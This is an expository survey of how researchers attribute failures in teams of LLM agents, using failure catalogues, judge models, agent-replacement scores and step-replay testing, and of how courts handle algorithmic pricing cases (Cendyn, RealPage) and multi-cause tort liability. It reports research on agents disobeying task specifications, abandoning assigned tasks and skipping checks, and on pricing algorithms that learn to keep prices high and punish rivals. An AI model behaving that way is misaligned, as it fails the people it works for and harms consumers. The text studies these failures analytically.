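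The experts disagreed, according to In and colleagues, because they had different ideas of a correct strategy. One might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first. In effect, each expert chose a different reference agent. But some of the disagreement may come from experts overlooking errors, since the logs of hand-designed teams averaged 33 steps and each took about half an hour to label.

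They also conclude that earlier benchmarks, rather than the models, caused the poor results. To test this, they ran each judge three times, ranked the steps by how often it marked them as at fault, and compared the ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.79 for automatically generated teams and 0.44 for hand-designed ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. The conclusion seems about half right, because the judges are clearly better than chance when several answers can count, but 0.44 is low enough that the models could be part of the problem too.

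### A catalogue of team failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, didn't look for a culprit at all. They studied 150 logs closely and sorted what went wrong into 14 kinds of failure, in three groups. They then applied the catalogue to more than 1,600 logs from seven team frameworks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the shares:

| Group | Share | Examples |
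|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Leaving the assigned task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The first two groups together make up three quarters of failures, but those failures aren't all clearly structural. An agent that disobeys its instructions is counted under system design, and one that wanders off its task is counted as misalignment between agents, but a more reliable model might have done neither. The groups describe where a failure showed up in the work. Finding out what would have prevented it requires replacing the agent or changing the rules.

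In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues predict that replacing agents with better models won't be enough, because even an organisation of capable members can fail badly if its structure is flawed. Some newer evidence fits this. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that forecast uncertain events. In a team whose members criticised one another's forecasts, the majority talked a correct minority out of its view. In a team that worked as a pipeline, later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team gave a confident forecast anyway. The paper argues that an investigator could predict from a team's design which kind of failure is likely. If so, the structure is a cause of the kind of failure that occurs, but this doesn't show that changing the structure would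 prevent failure.

The catalogue also depends on the agent teams it was drawn from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that those teams shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the catalogued failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

Several failures usually occur in the same run. When IBM and UC Berkeley applied the catalogue to 310 logs of agents handling computer outages, they counted an average of 2.6 kinds of failure per log for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They report that one early mistake can set off many later ones. If so, a developer could remove most of the failures by fixing the first, but can't tell from a count alone whether the failures are linked or independent.

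Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* started with 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and dropped 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. A benchmark that drops such cases can't test whether a judge recognises them.

### Removing, replacing and rewriting agents

Reading logs can only suggest causes. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, ran teams again with some of their agents changed, and found that the agent that matters most depends on the change. They argue that an investigator has to make three choices before calculating any score:

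1. The *intervention*, which is what happens to the agent. An investigator can remove it, ask a judge to imagine its absence, give its role to a different model, or improve its prompt.
2. The *weights*, which determine how much each possible group of other changed agents counts.
3. The *outcome*, such as the share of tasks completed, the cost, or an ethics score.

Agent i's score is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_i(S)\,\bigl[\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\bigr]$$

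where ν(S) is the team's average result after the investigator has changed the agents in S and left the rest alone. Putting all the weight on the empty group means changing one agent at a time in an otherwise intact team. The Shapley weights average over every order of changing the agents. A negative score means that the change made the team worse, so a useful agent gets a negative score for removal.

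In the main experiments, teams of four or five GPT-5.4 agents, sometimes with an orchestrator, worked on planning in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office tasks (WorkBench), web research and programming. The agents worked alone, all talked to each other, talked only to the orchestrator, or talked to both each other and the orchestrator. The table shows what each intervention cost on PlanCraft, and how evenly it spread the scores among the agents in teams where they talked only to the orchestrator. Evenness ranges from 0, when only one agent mattered, to 1, when every agent mattered equally.

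| Intervention | Text processed (million tokens) | Evenness of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the agent | 2.2 | 0.58 |
| Imagining its absence | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Giving its role to another model | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| Improving its prompt | 8.1 | 0.81 |

Scoring agents by removing them concentrates the scores on the orchestrator, because the team can barely function without one. If the orchestrator's model is replaced instead, the role stays filled and the scores even out. Much of the removal score therefore measures the agent's position, and treating it as a measure of the agent's quality would blame or praise the agent for the team's structure.

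Imagining an agent's absence takes by far the least work of any intervention, and courts do much the same when they apply a but-for test without a written model. The method was unreliable here. On PlanCraft, the judge wrongly predicted whether the reduced team would succeed in 30–52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5 mini and overestimated the reduced teams more. Standard ways of improving a judge, such as having it revise its answer, didn't consistently help. The judges' predictions seem to rest on the assumption that the remaining agents will cover for the missing one.

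Simpler weights, by contrast, are often nearly as accurate. Changing one agent at a time ranked the agents in roughly the same order as Shapley weights did. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on the intervention. The simpler method also used only a twelfth to a half as much text as Shapley weights. Part of this agreement in rankings comes from indispensable agents, which every method puts at the top. When Lu and colleagues kept the indispensable agent in place and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average.

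The agreement broke down where two agents did the same job. On WorkBench, two agents shared a role handling customer records and email, and the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50. Suppose such a team completes 60% of its tasks with either or both of these agents and 20% with neither. Its successes are then overdetermined, as harms can be, and removing one agent changes nothing. One-at-a-time removal therefore scores both at zero, and a developer might delete both. Shapley weights score each at −20 points, the average of losing nothing when it is removed first and 40 points when it is removed second.

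Lu and colleagues' audit of MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that discusses medical cases, shows how much the other two choices matter. They replaced the model behind each role in turn with Qwen 3.5, then measured the team's diagnostic accuracy and its score on medical ethics questions. The roles ranked in nearly opposite order on the two measures. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but improved the ethics score more than any other replacement, while replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered both.

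The researchers then acted on these results. Replacing the models behind three agents (the Specialist, the Triage agent and a reviewer of the others' reasoning) raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Removing three agents lowered the score by 4.6 points. These may not have been the same three, because the agents are ranked separately for each intervention. A hospital that learned only that certain agents "lower the ethics score" might well remove them, which could make the team's answers less ethical.

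The same mistake is possible with prompts. An earlier method chose which agent's prompt to improve by calculating what would happen without each agent. Improving the top-ranked agent's prompt brought the teams to an average of 44.2% of tasks completed across the benchmarks. Choosing the agent by directly testing the effect of better prompts brought them to 48.0%. A score is a good guide only to the intervention used to calculate it, so retraining an agent, removing it and suing its supplier each require a different calculation.

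Of these interventions, only removal changes how the agents are connected, because an agent's links disappear with it. Lu and colleagues compared four ways of connecting the agents, but they calculated the agents' scores separately for each. An investigator can use the scores to identify which agent to change in a given structure, but would have to compare the same team's results across structures to find out whether the structure caused the failures.

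### Editing one step and running the rest again

Lu and colleagues' scores are averages over many tasks, but an investigator usually has one failure to explain. Ma and colleagues built DoVer ("do-then-verify") for such cases. It treats a judge's answer as a guess to test. It splits the log into attempts, one for each plan the team tried, and asks a judge to identify the error in each. It then runs a replacement test on a single action by rewriting the orchestrator's plan or instruction at the suspected step, keeping everything before that step, and letting the team continue from there.

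Because language models' responses vary, DoVer runs each edited attempt three times. A guess counts as validated if at least two runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the runs fail and make little progress even though the agents followed the new instruction in at least two of them. Most of the remaining results are inconclusive, usually because an agent didn't or couldn't follow the instruction.

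Ma and colleagues tested 234 guesses on web research and similar tasks. The tests validated 49, partly validated 16, refuted 46 and were inconclusive for the other 123. A judge's guess was therefore about as likely to be refuted as validated. The edited runs succeeded 18% of the time on the harder tasks and 28% on the easier ones. On mathematics problems with a different team framework, they succeeded 49% of the time. By comparison, two methods that had a model criticise the final answer and try again fixed none of 26 failed cases.

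In one of the refuted guesses, on a question about a train's arrival time, the judge blamed the browsing agent for not finding a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, and it did, but the team still failed. This isn't surprising, because the agent had already opened that file in the original run. A reader of the log could easily have accepted the judge's explanation.

Other refutations are less reliable. If two errors were each enough to ruin a run, DoVer will rule out both, because it corrects only one at a time and the other still ruins the run. An investigator has to change both at once, as with Shops B and C in the book market.

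A validated guess can still be wrong, because the new instruction may contain a hint that rescues the team from an error made elsewhere, or the team may have better luck the second time. Rerunning the attempt from the same step without the edit would help to rule out luck. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same failure. Each edited step is then a but-for cause, so more than one step can correctly be called decisive.

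The inconclusive results helped reveal limits in the browsing agent. In one case, DoVer told the agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down a single page. After Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved how the agent read PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive. Better instructions from the orchestrator had not been enough in those cases because the browsing agent couldn't carry them out. DoVer can't find such faults by itself because it edits only the orchestrator's messages.

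There is some evidence that judges improve when they can run tests themselves. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people and models had to decide whether a programming task failed because of the agent or a defect in the task. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run code, scored 0.83 for agreement, close to the 0.93 that people scored with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Weaker judges tended to blame the task for the agent's mistakes. Running code didn't help every model, however.

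Even in this favourable setting, Ma and colleagues couldn't use the failures published with Who&When or with Cemri and colleagues' catalogue, because the logs contained the agents' messages but not the saved state needed to restart a team partway through. They had to run the tasks again, collect new failures and save the state at every step. Any duty to keep logs would have to cover the saved state too if investigators are to test explanations instead of only reading the record.

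## Shared pricing software in court: the casino-hotel and rent cases

Unlike the developers of a failed AI team, hotel guests who think a pricing program made them overpay can't rerun the program or read its code. In an American court, they usually see the supplier's internal records only if a judge first decides that their accusation is plausible. Two federal appeals courts have had to make this decision about software from the same supplier, Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, ruled against guests of Las Vegas hotels in 2025. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, let guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels continue their case in 2026. A government case against RealPage, whose rent software Calder-Wang and Kim studied, ended in a settlement that changes how the software works.

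### Agreements and parallel prices

All three cases rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, since every contract restrains somebody. A seller acting alone can't violate Section 1, however much it charges. Tacit collusion, which lawyers call *consciously parallel* conduct, doesn't violate it either, because the sellers never agree on anything.

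An agreement between competitors to fix prices, by contrast, is illegal *per se*, which means that, as with spoofing, nobody has to prove that it affected the market. Customers who want compensation still have to show that they lost money, and can then recover three times the loss. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

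Competitors can also conspire through a go-between, in what lawyers call a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*. The hub is a company that deals with all the competitors, such as a software supplier, and the competitors are the spokes. The *rim* is an agreement among the competitors themselves. Without a rim, the competitors only have separate contracts with the same supplier.

Conspirators seldom leave a written agreement, so plaintiffs may rely on circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices alone aren't enough, so courts also look for *plus factors*. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit listed three kinds: a motive to fix prices, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances.

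These rules are the legal version of the question of whether to attribute harm to agents or to structure. To decide whether a firm acted against its own interest, a court runs a kind of replacement test by asking whether an independent firm in the defendant's place would have done the same. The usual reference agent is a firm in a competitive market. But where there are only a few sellers, an independent firm might also keep its price high because it expects the others to match any cut. The Third Circuit accepts that in such markets the first two plus factors may only describe how the market works.

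An investigator who reaches that point has learned that the market's structure may explain the high prices. This is useful to the investigator, but a plaintiff under Section 1 can lose the case because of it. The law forbids agreements, and independent sellers in such a market can easily keep prices high without one.

### Las Vegas: separate licences

The Las Vegas guests sued Cendyn and several hotel operators on the Strip, including Caesars, Wynn and Treasure Island. Cendyn's main program, GuestRev, recommends room prices at least once a day, using data from the hotel and its competitors' public prices. A hotel can have the recommended prices uploaded automatically, and its staff need special permission to override them. The guests cited Cendyn's advertised claim that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations.

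The guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices, which would be a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. They also claimed that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices. The trial judge dismissed both claims, and the guests dropped the first on appeal.

The Ninth Circuit had to assume that the hotels had no agreement with one another. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) wrote that Section 1 requires a causal link between the disputed agreement and a restraint on competition, and he found no such link. Each licence obliged a hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software. The hotel could still set its own prices or buy other software. Higher prices alone didn't prove a restraint, because firms acting independently may also raise prices.

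The guests argued that the court should consider the licences' effect "in the aggregate". Bea replied that courts can't add up independent contracts when no single contract has a "discrete effect" on competition. His approach resembles assigning blame by changing one agent at a time, and it can miss a joint harm for the same reason. In the German towns with two petrol stations, pricing software raised margins only when both stations used it. A court would find that each station's licence had no effect if it assumed the other station had no software, and the whole effect if it assumed the other station already had it.

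The hotels could answer that a firm shouldn't be liable for what its competitor buys. That is a reasonable point about fault, but the licences could still have affected prices. The American Antitrust Institute, which asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, objected that the ruling would exempt from antitrust scrutiny an increasingly common practice that experts agree can raise prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026.

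### Atlantic City: looking for the rim

The Atlantic City case concerns the same family of Cendyn products, and Caesars is a defendant in both. At this stage, the Third Circuit had to treat the guests' factual allegations, which are still untested at trial, as true and read them in the guests' favour.

According to the complaint, the hotels continuously sent Cendyn their current room prices and occupancy, which were not public. The software analysed each hotel's data together with its competitors' and recommended new rates several times a day. These rates went straight into the hotels' booking systems. The hotels could change the rates, but Cendyn allegedly told them to do so only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances", and scored each hotel on how often it overrode a recommendation. The hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations.

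The guests also pointed to the hotels' results. From 2017 to 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8%, while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022, they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, though some of that increase must have been inflation. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, doesn't fit the pattern well, because its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

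Falling occupancy matters more at a casino-hotel than at other hotels because guests also gamble. Suppose a casino-hotel rents 800 of its 1,000 rooms at $150 a night, and each occupied room brings in another $100 from the casino, for a total of $200,000. If cutting the price to $130 would fill 900 rooms, it would take in $207,000. At a hotel without a casino, the same cut would lower revenue from $120,000 to $117,000, so it would keep its price at $150. The guests argued that a casino-hotel with empty rooms should have cut its rates, and that at least some would have done so unless they had agreed not to.

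The Third Circuit found this persuasive, writing that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. But the same opinion describes another explanation in general terms. If rivals matched the cut to $130 at once, and the hotel filled only 820 rooms, it would take in $188,600. An owner who expected this would stay at $150 without agreeing to anything. The guests didn't have to rule this out yet, because a complaint only has to make an agreement plausible, but they will need better evidence later.

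The court's other reasons are stronger because they point to assurances that a hotel following its own forecasts would not need. The guests alleged that each hotel knew that the recommendations used its rivals' private data and that its rivals knew this too. A Cendyn executive also encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and Cendyn allegedly led discussions with industry managers, including some from the defendant hotels, on how to avoid price wars.

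The trial judge had dismissed the case partly because the hotels adopted the software at different times over fourteen years, which suggests they did not coordinate the decision. The Third Circuit answered that the relevant conduct was using the software together from 2018, not buying it. The software could also have become better at coordinating prices as it improved and as more hotels supplied data. This is technically plausible, but it makes the date of the alleged agreement harder to establish. A hotel that bought a forecasting tool in 2004 could have become part of a price-fixing scheme years later, and the guests will presumably have to show when its managers realised this.

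The trial judge had also wanted more detail on how the software exchanged information. The appeals court considered this unreasonable because Cendyn keeps the workings of its software secret and the guests did not yet have access to its records. The court stressed that it was drawing no conclusions about how the software works.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
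| Rivals' private data | No allegation that Cendyn pooled or shared it | Allegedly combined to produce recommendations |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's advertising | 90%, according to the complaint |
| Hotels adopted the software | 2004 to 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Agreement among hotels | Claim dropped on appeal | Main claim |
| Result on appeal | Dismissal upheld | Case revived |

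Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as breaking from the Ninth. The results conflict, but the courts answered different questions. The Ninth Circuit decided whether separate licences restrain trade when the hotels have not agreed with one another, while the Third Circuit decided whether the guests had alleged enough to suggest that the hotels had agreed. Bea noted that the analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, which the Atlantic City guests allege happened in their case.

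The Third Circuit disagrees more sharply with the trial judge in the Las Vegas case, who had rejected the hub-and-spoke claim. The Atlantic City trial judge followed that reasoning, and the Third Circuit overturned it. The Ninth Circuit never reviewed the Las Vegas judge's ruling on the claim because the guests had dropped it.

Lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher suggest in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) that the revived case could lead to Supreme Court review. As of early December 2026, there were no news reports that the defendants had asked for such a review or a rehearing.

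Neither court has settled the factual question of whether Cendyn's software combined rivals' private data. The answer could differ between the two cities, but the courts' different results don't show that it does. If the old data and program versions survive, an expert could rerun the software with only one hotel's private data and compare the recommended prices with the originals. This rule-change test would show whether pooling data changed the recommendations, but not what the hotels would have done with different recommendations.

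### The right to buy the same tool

The defendants' best argument is that independent firms are allowed to buy the same useful tool. Bea imagines a research company that studies what visitors to the Strip want. Several hotels hire it, learn that gamblers like to sleep late, and start charging for a later check-out. Customers pay more, but the hotels still have the same incentive to compete for them. If the law forbade this, a hotel might have to hire a worse adviser because a competitor had already hired the best one.

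The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the defendants in Atlantic City, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formulas in Excel. The Third Circuit agreed that using the same software is not in itself an offence, but said the guests had alleged much more. Unlike the software they described, a spreadsheet doesn't collect confidential data from every petrol station in town and send each one a price, with each owner confident that the others won't undercut it. The court borrowed a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If "a guy named Bob" may not collect competitors' confidential pricing strategies and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

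This answers the argument where the supplier pools private data, but a supplier could coordinate prices without pooling it. In the earlier example of two online shops, each charges £10.50 and earns about £331 a day when they set prices separately and at the same time. A supplier advising both could recommend £21, at which each would earn £441, without revealing either shop's secrets to the other. But either shop could earn £588 by overriding the advice and charging £14 while its rival stayed at £21.

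A shop that always accepts a recommended price of £10.50 is taking good advice, but one that always accepts £21 is giving up £147 a day, at least until its rival reacts, and that needs explaining. The 90% acceptance rate in the hotel cases therefore means little until someone compares the recommended prices with those that would have been best for each hotel alone. If the recommended prices were higher, the scoring of overrides would be important evidence, because it would have discouraged hotels from making a profitable price cut.

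Neither court requires the hotels to have accepted every recommendation. Bea cites a 1960 case in which car dealers circulated a non-binding price list. The court still upheld their association's conviction because the dealers had agreed to use the list as a starting point. Arnold & Porter (2025) report that US enforcement agencies went further in the software cases. In the agencies' view, a supplier's invitation to act together, followed by competitors signing up, can be enough even if the competitors never agree directly with one another, because their separate contracts help to form the rim.

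### RealPage: changing the software

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out three accusations: that RealPage and the landlords unlawfully shared private data, that they agreed to use software that aligned their pricing, and that RealPage used its store of data to monopolise the market for rent software. The last falls under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolies and doesn't require an agreement.

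The department and RealPage filed a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage admitted nothing, and no court ruled on the accusations. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains these main changes:

| Part of the service | What the department alleged | Under the settlement |
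|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Uses competing landlords' private data | Uses the owner's private data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Uses competing landlords' private data | Such data must be at least 12 months old and not from current leases |
| Upper and lower limits | Rents can exceed the ceiling but not fall below the floor | Landlords can allow equal movement past both |
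| Accepting recommendations | Software can accept them automatically | Each landlord sets its own conditions, with no rewards for accepting or obstacles to overriding |
| User meetings | Landlords discuss pricing strategies | RealPage may not host such discussions |

The settlement treats training and recommending differently because they use data for different purposes. In training, the software might learn from thousands of old leases how likely tenants are to renew after a rent increase. When recommending a rent, it applies what it learned to a particular building. Year-old leases are enough for learning how tenants generally behave, but they don't show that the building across the road has ten empty flats today.

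RealPage may train only one model on competing landlords' old private rents, and that model predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. Its three existing models must not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and new models trained on such data must not distinguish between areas within the country at all. This should make it harder for a model to learn what the landlords in one city have in common.

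The settlement changes how the software applies upper and lower limits to its recommendations. Suppose it calculates from competitors' rents that a flat should cost between $1,800 and $2,200. Under the old rule, if demand is weak and the model's estimate is $1,710, the recommendation rises to $1,800, but an estimate of $2,310 when demand is strong can stand. Under the settlement, a landlord who allows rents to go 5% over the ceiling must also be able to let them go 5% below the floor, so $1,710 becomes possible. The software also can't use competitors' private data to calculate the range. A rule that stops only price cuts can raise average rents even if every forecast is accurate, so the change to the limits could matter as much as the restrictions on data.

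A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for at least three years, and the department may inspect RealPage's code. The hotel guests had far less power to investigate when they wrote their complaints.

The settlement amounts to a test of new rules in the real rental market, since the same landlords can keep using the same supplier. But several things change at once, as they did with the pause in E-mini trading. If rents fall, it will be hard to tell whether the limits on data, the new price limits or the end of the meetings made the difference. Introducing the changes in different cities at different times would have made this easier.

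Critics doubt that limiting private data is enough. One critic quoted in Common Dreams argues that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. Calder-Wang and Kim's results give this argument some support, because they found signs of joint pricing among users of both YieldStar and LRO. YieldStar automatically draws on competitors' private data, whereas LRO uses data that landlords enter themselves. Landlords have sometimes entered private information about competitors, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of private data, but it suggests that coordination may not require automatic pooling.

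The Justice Department has also pursued the landlords, and in July 2026 it filed a proposed settlement with one of them, Willow Bridge. In its impact statement, the department alleges an agreement in which Willow Bridge and its competitors each contracted with RealPage, understanding that using its software would probably align their prices. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would forbid Willow Bridge from agreeing with other owners, even tacitly, on which pricing product to use. Willow Bridge could still choose RealPage's revised software independently, even if its competitors use it too. The restrictions on pricing products don't apply to ordinary spreadsheets.

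### Separate programs that learn high prices

None of this applies to sellers whose programs learn separately to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers had no common supplier advising them and exchanged no private data. Two shops that each use GPT-4 share a supplier, but Fish and colleagues' sellers reached high prices without sending each other messages. In Lee's mixed markets, the models came from different companies, so there was no hub. The owners in such a market may not know that their competitors use a program.

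A plaintiff could still look for plus factors, such as conduct against a seller's own interest, but that test might clear programs that had learned to punish competition and cast suspicion on ones that had made a mistake. Retaliation made price cuts unprofitable for Calvano and colleagues' sellers, so keeping prices high was in each seller's own interest, and a court would have no reason to infer an agreement from a refusal to cut. Asker and colleagues' short-sighted sellers missed price cuts that would have earned them more, so they appear to have given up profit to honour an agreement when they had only learned badly.

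## Who is liable when no single agent did wrong

An antitrust claim under Section 1 requires an agreement, while tort law, under which people claim compensation for wrongful harm, does not. Judges were applying tort law to harms with several causes long before software existed, but most of their solutions assume that each defendant did something wrong.

Suppose five firms each use an agent to charge a fleet of electric vans overnight, when power is cheap. One night the price drops and all five agents start charging at once. The local transformer, which can supply three fleets at once but not four, overheats and sets fire to a neighbour's house worth €1 million. Removing any one agent would not have prevented the fire, but a rule that staggered the charging times would have.

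### Several causes in tort law

All five firms were negligent if a careful firm would have bought a €50,000 device that delays charging when the network is under strain. Even then, the owner of the house gets nothing under the but-for test, because the harm is overdetermined, meaning it would have happened even if one of the firms had bought the device.

The *NESS test* (for "necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this result. It counts an act as a cause if the act belongs to a group of acts that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives the example of three people who push a car over a cliff when two could have managed it. Any four of the fleets form a group of this kind, so each of the five firms is a cause. The American Law Institute recommends the test in its latest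 *Restatement*, an influential summary of US tort law.

Under *joint and several liability*, the owner can then collect the full €1 million from any one firm, which can reclaim €200,000 from each of the others if they share equally. If two firms are bankrupt, the other three bear the loss. Under purely *several* liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the owner would get €600,000 in that case. Joint and several liability applies only to firms that a court has already found to be causes, so it would not apply here under a strict but-for test.

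The choice of test also affects whether firms take care. Under the but-for test, if every firm expects the others to do without the device, none has a reason to buy it, because none will have to pay for the harm. But if two firms already have it, neither will give it up, because that would leave four fleets unprotected and make the firm a but-for cause. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that a good equilibrium always exists under this test, and many economists concluded that the test was adequate. Lando and Schweizer show that a bad equilibrium can also exist when harms are overdetermined. If each negligent firm owes €200,000 instead, a firm does better to spend €50,000 on the device, at least until two firms have it and the fire can no longer happen.

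Two other American doctrines address a different problem, where nobody knows who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at the same time and a shot hit a companion in the eye. Since he couldn't prove whose shot it was, the California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could clear himself. This doctrine, called *alternative liability*, would shift the burden of proof to the van firms, but each could still prove that the fire would have happened anyway.

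In an introduction to a 2022 reissue of *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016), the economist Bruno Deffains writes that splitting a loss of 100 equally between two possible culprits makes two mistakes, because an innocent person pays 50 and the guilty one pays 50 too little.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a drug had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Many companies had sold the drug, and the daughters couldn't tell whose their mothers had taken. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Under this *market-share liability*, the van firms might pay by fleet size. But if any four fleets are enough to cause the fire, a small fleet contributes as much as a large one. The doctrine would suit a case in which one of several interchangeable language models did the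 damage and no record shows which.

### Dividing the damages

Once a court has decided who must pay, the defendants still have to divide the damages. Ferey and Dehez propose using the Shapley value for this and argue that courts already use a version of it. Their main example is *Webb v Barclays Bank*, a 2001 English case. Mrs Webb, who had a weak leg after childhood polio, worked for the bank and fell on its badly maintained forecourt. Hospital doctors then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled with her for £165,953 and asked the hospital trust to contribute.

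The Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the additional harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank's separate effect is therefore £53,945. The trust's is zero, because its doctors would not have advised an amputation without the fall. The remaining £112,008 is an interaction term. The court made the bank pay for the fall and 25% of the interaction term. It made the trust pay the other 75%, because it considered the trust much more responsible for the amputation.

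This is a *weighted Shapley value*, which divides each interaction term in proportion to chosen weights instead of equally. It also matches a two-step method in the *Restatement*, under which a court first divides the harm by causation as far as possible and then the rest by responsibility.

| Rule | Bank pays | Trust pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | £109,949 | £56,004 | £165,953 |
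| The court's weights | £81,947 | £84,006 | £165,953 |
| Each pays for all the harm it could have prevented | £165,953 | £112,008 | £277,961 |

Adding weights answers the objection that courts consider fault as well as causation, but it also makes the formula's fit with the court's decision less impressive. When each wrong adds to the harm from the one before, weights can be chosen to produce any division in which each defendant pays at least the harm it would have caused alone and at most the harm it added. The formula could therefore have matched any payment by the bank between £53,945 and £165,953. Within those limits, the amount depends entirely on the judge's view of fault.

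No such limits exist for the van fire. No firm added anything to what the other four would have done, so none should pay anything, but the owner has still lost €1 million. Ferey and Dehez reach the same result for two fires that would each have destroyed a house. The ordinary Shapley value still divides the loss, assigning half to each fire and €200,000 to each van firm. Ferey and Dehez study such cases further in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* recommends the Shapley value for dividing compensation among members of a cartel, where each member is at least known to have broken the law.

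As the last row of the table shows, a party that pays for only part of the harm it could have prevented has less reason to prevent it. But making both parties pay in full would collect far more than Mrs Webb lost. Ferey and Dehez accept this trade-off and are more concerned with fairness. The trade-off matters less under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes due care pays nothing.

The evidence is a bigger obstacle. The court in *Webb* needed only two figures, but when several causes act at once, a court needs a figure for every group of defendants. For the van fire, an engineer who knows the transformer's capacity can work these figures out. Asbestos cases are harder, because a worker may have breathed in fibres at several firms, and only epidemiological models can suggest how much risk each combination created. Cases in which agents react to one another, as in the flash crash, are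 harder still.

Courts can also resolve gaps in the evidence against defendants. As Lando and Schweizer read the *Restatement*, a victim need only show that a firm's negligence caused some of the damage. If nobody can then separate the firm's part from the rest, the firm is treated as having caused all of it.

### When everyone took reasonable care

Lando and Schweizer also use an example of two polluting firms to show how much harm a negligence rule can leave uncompensated. The harm equals the square of the firms' total emissions, and a firm is negligent if it emits more than 10 units. Firm A emits 15 and Firm B emits 25, so the harm is 40² = 1,600. If each had emitted the permitted 10 units, the harm would have been 20² = 400.

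If the reference agent is a careful firm, the Shapley value assigns 300 of the harm to A and 900 to B. These shares cover the 1,200 that their negligence added, but no one is liable for the other 400. A single firm emitting 10 units would cause only 100 in harm, so half of the 400 arises only because two careful firms are polluting the same place.

The van fire could be a harm of this kind. If no delaying device existed, and no careful firm could have known about the other fleets, the firms would owe nothing in negligence, however the court defined causation. To recover anything, the owner would need a rule that doesn't depend on fault.

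### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability is one such rule. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024), a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Free software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. However, if an AI system's continued learning changes it substantially, the changed system counts as newly supplied from that moment.

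A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under Article 7 of the directive, courts must consider all the circumstances, including two that matter for groups of agents. One is the foreseeable effect on the product of other products that people can be expected to use with it, for example in a smart home. The other is the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

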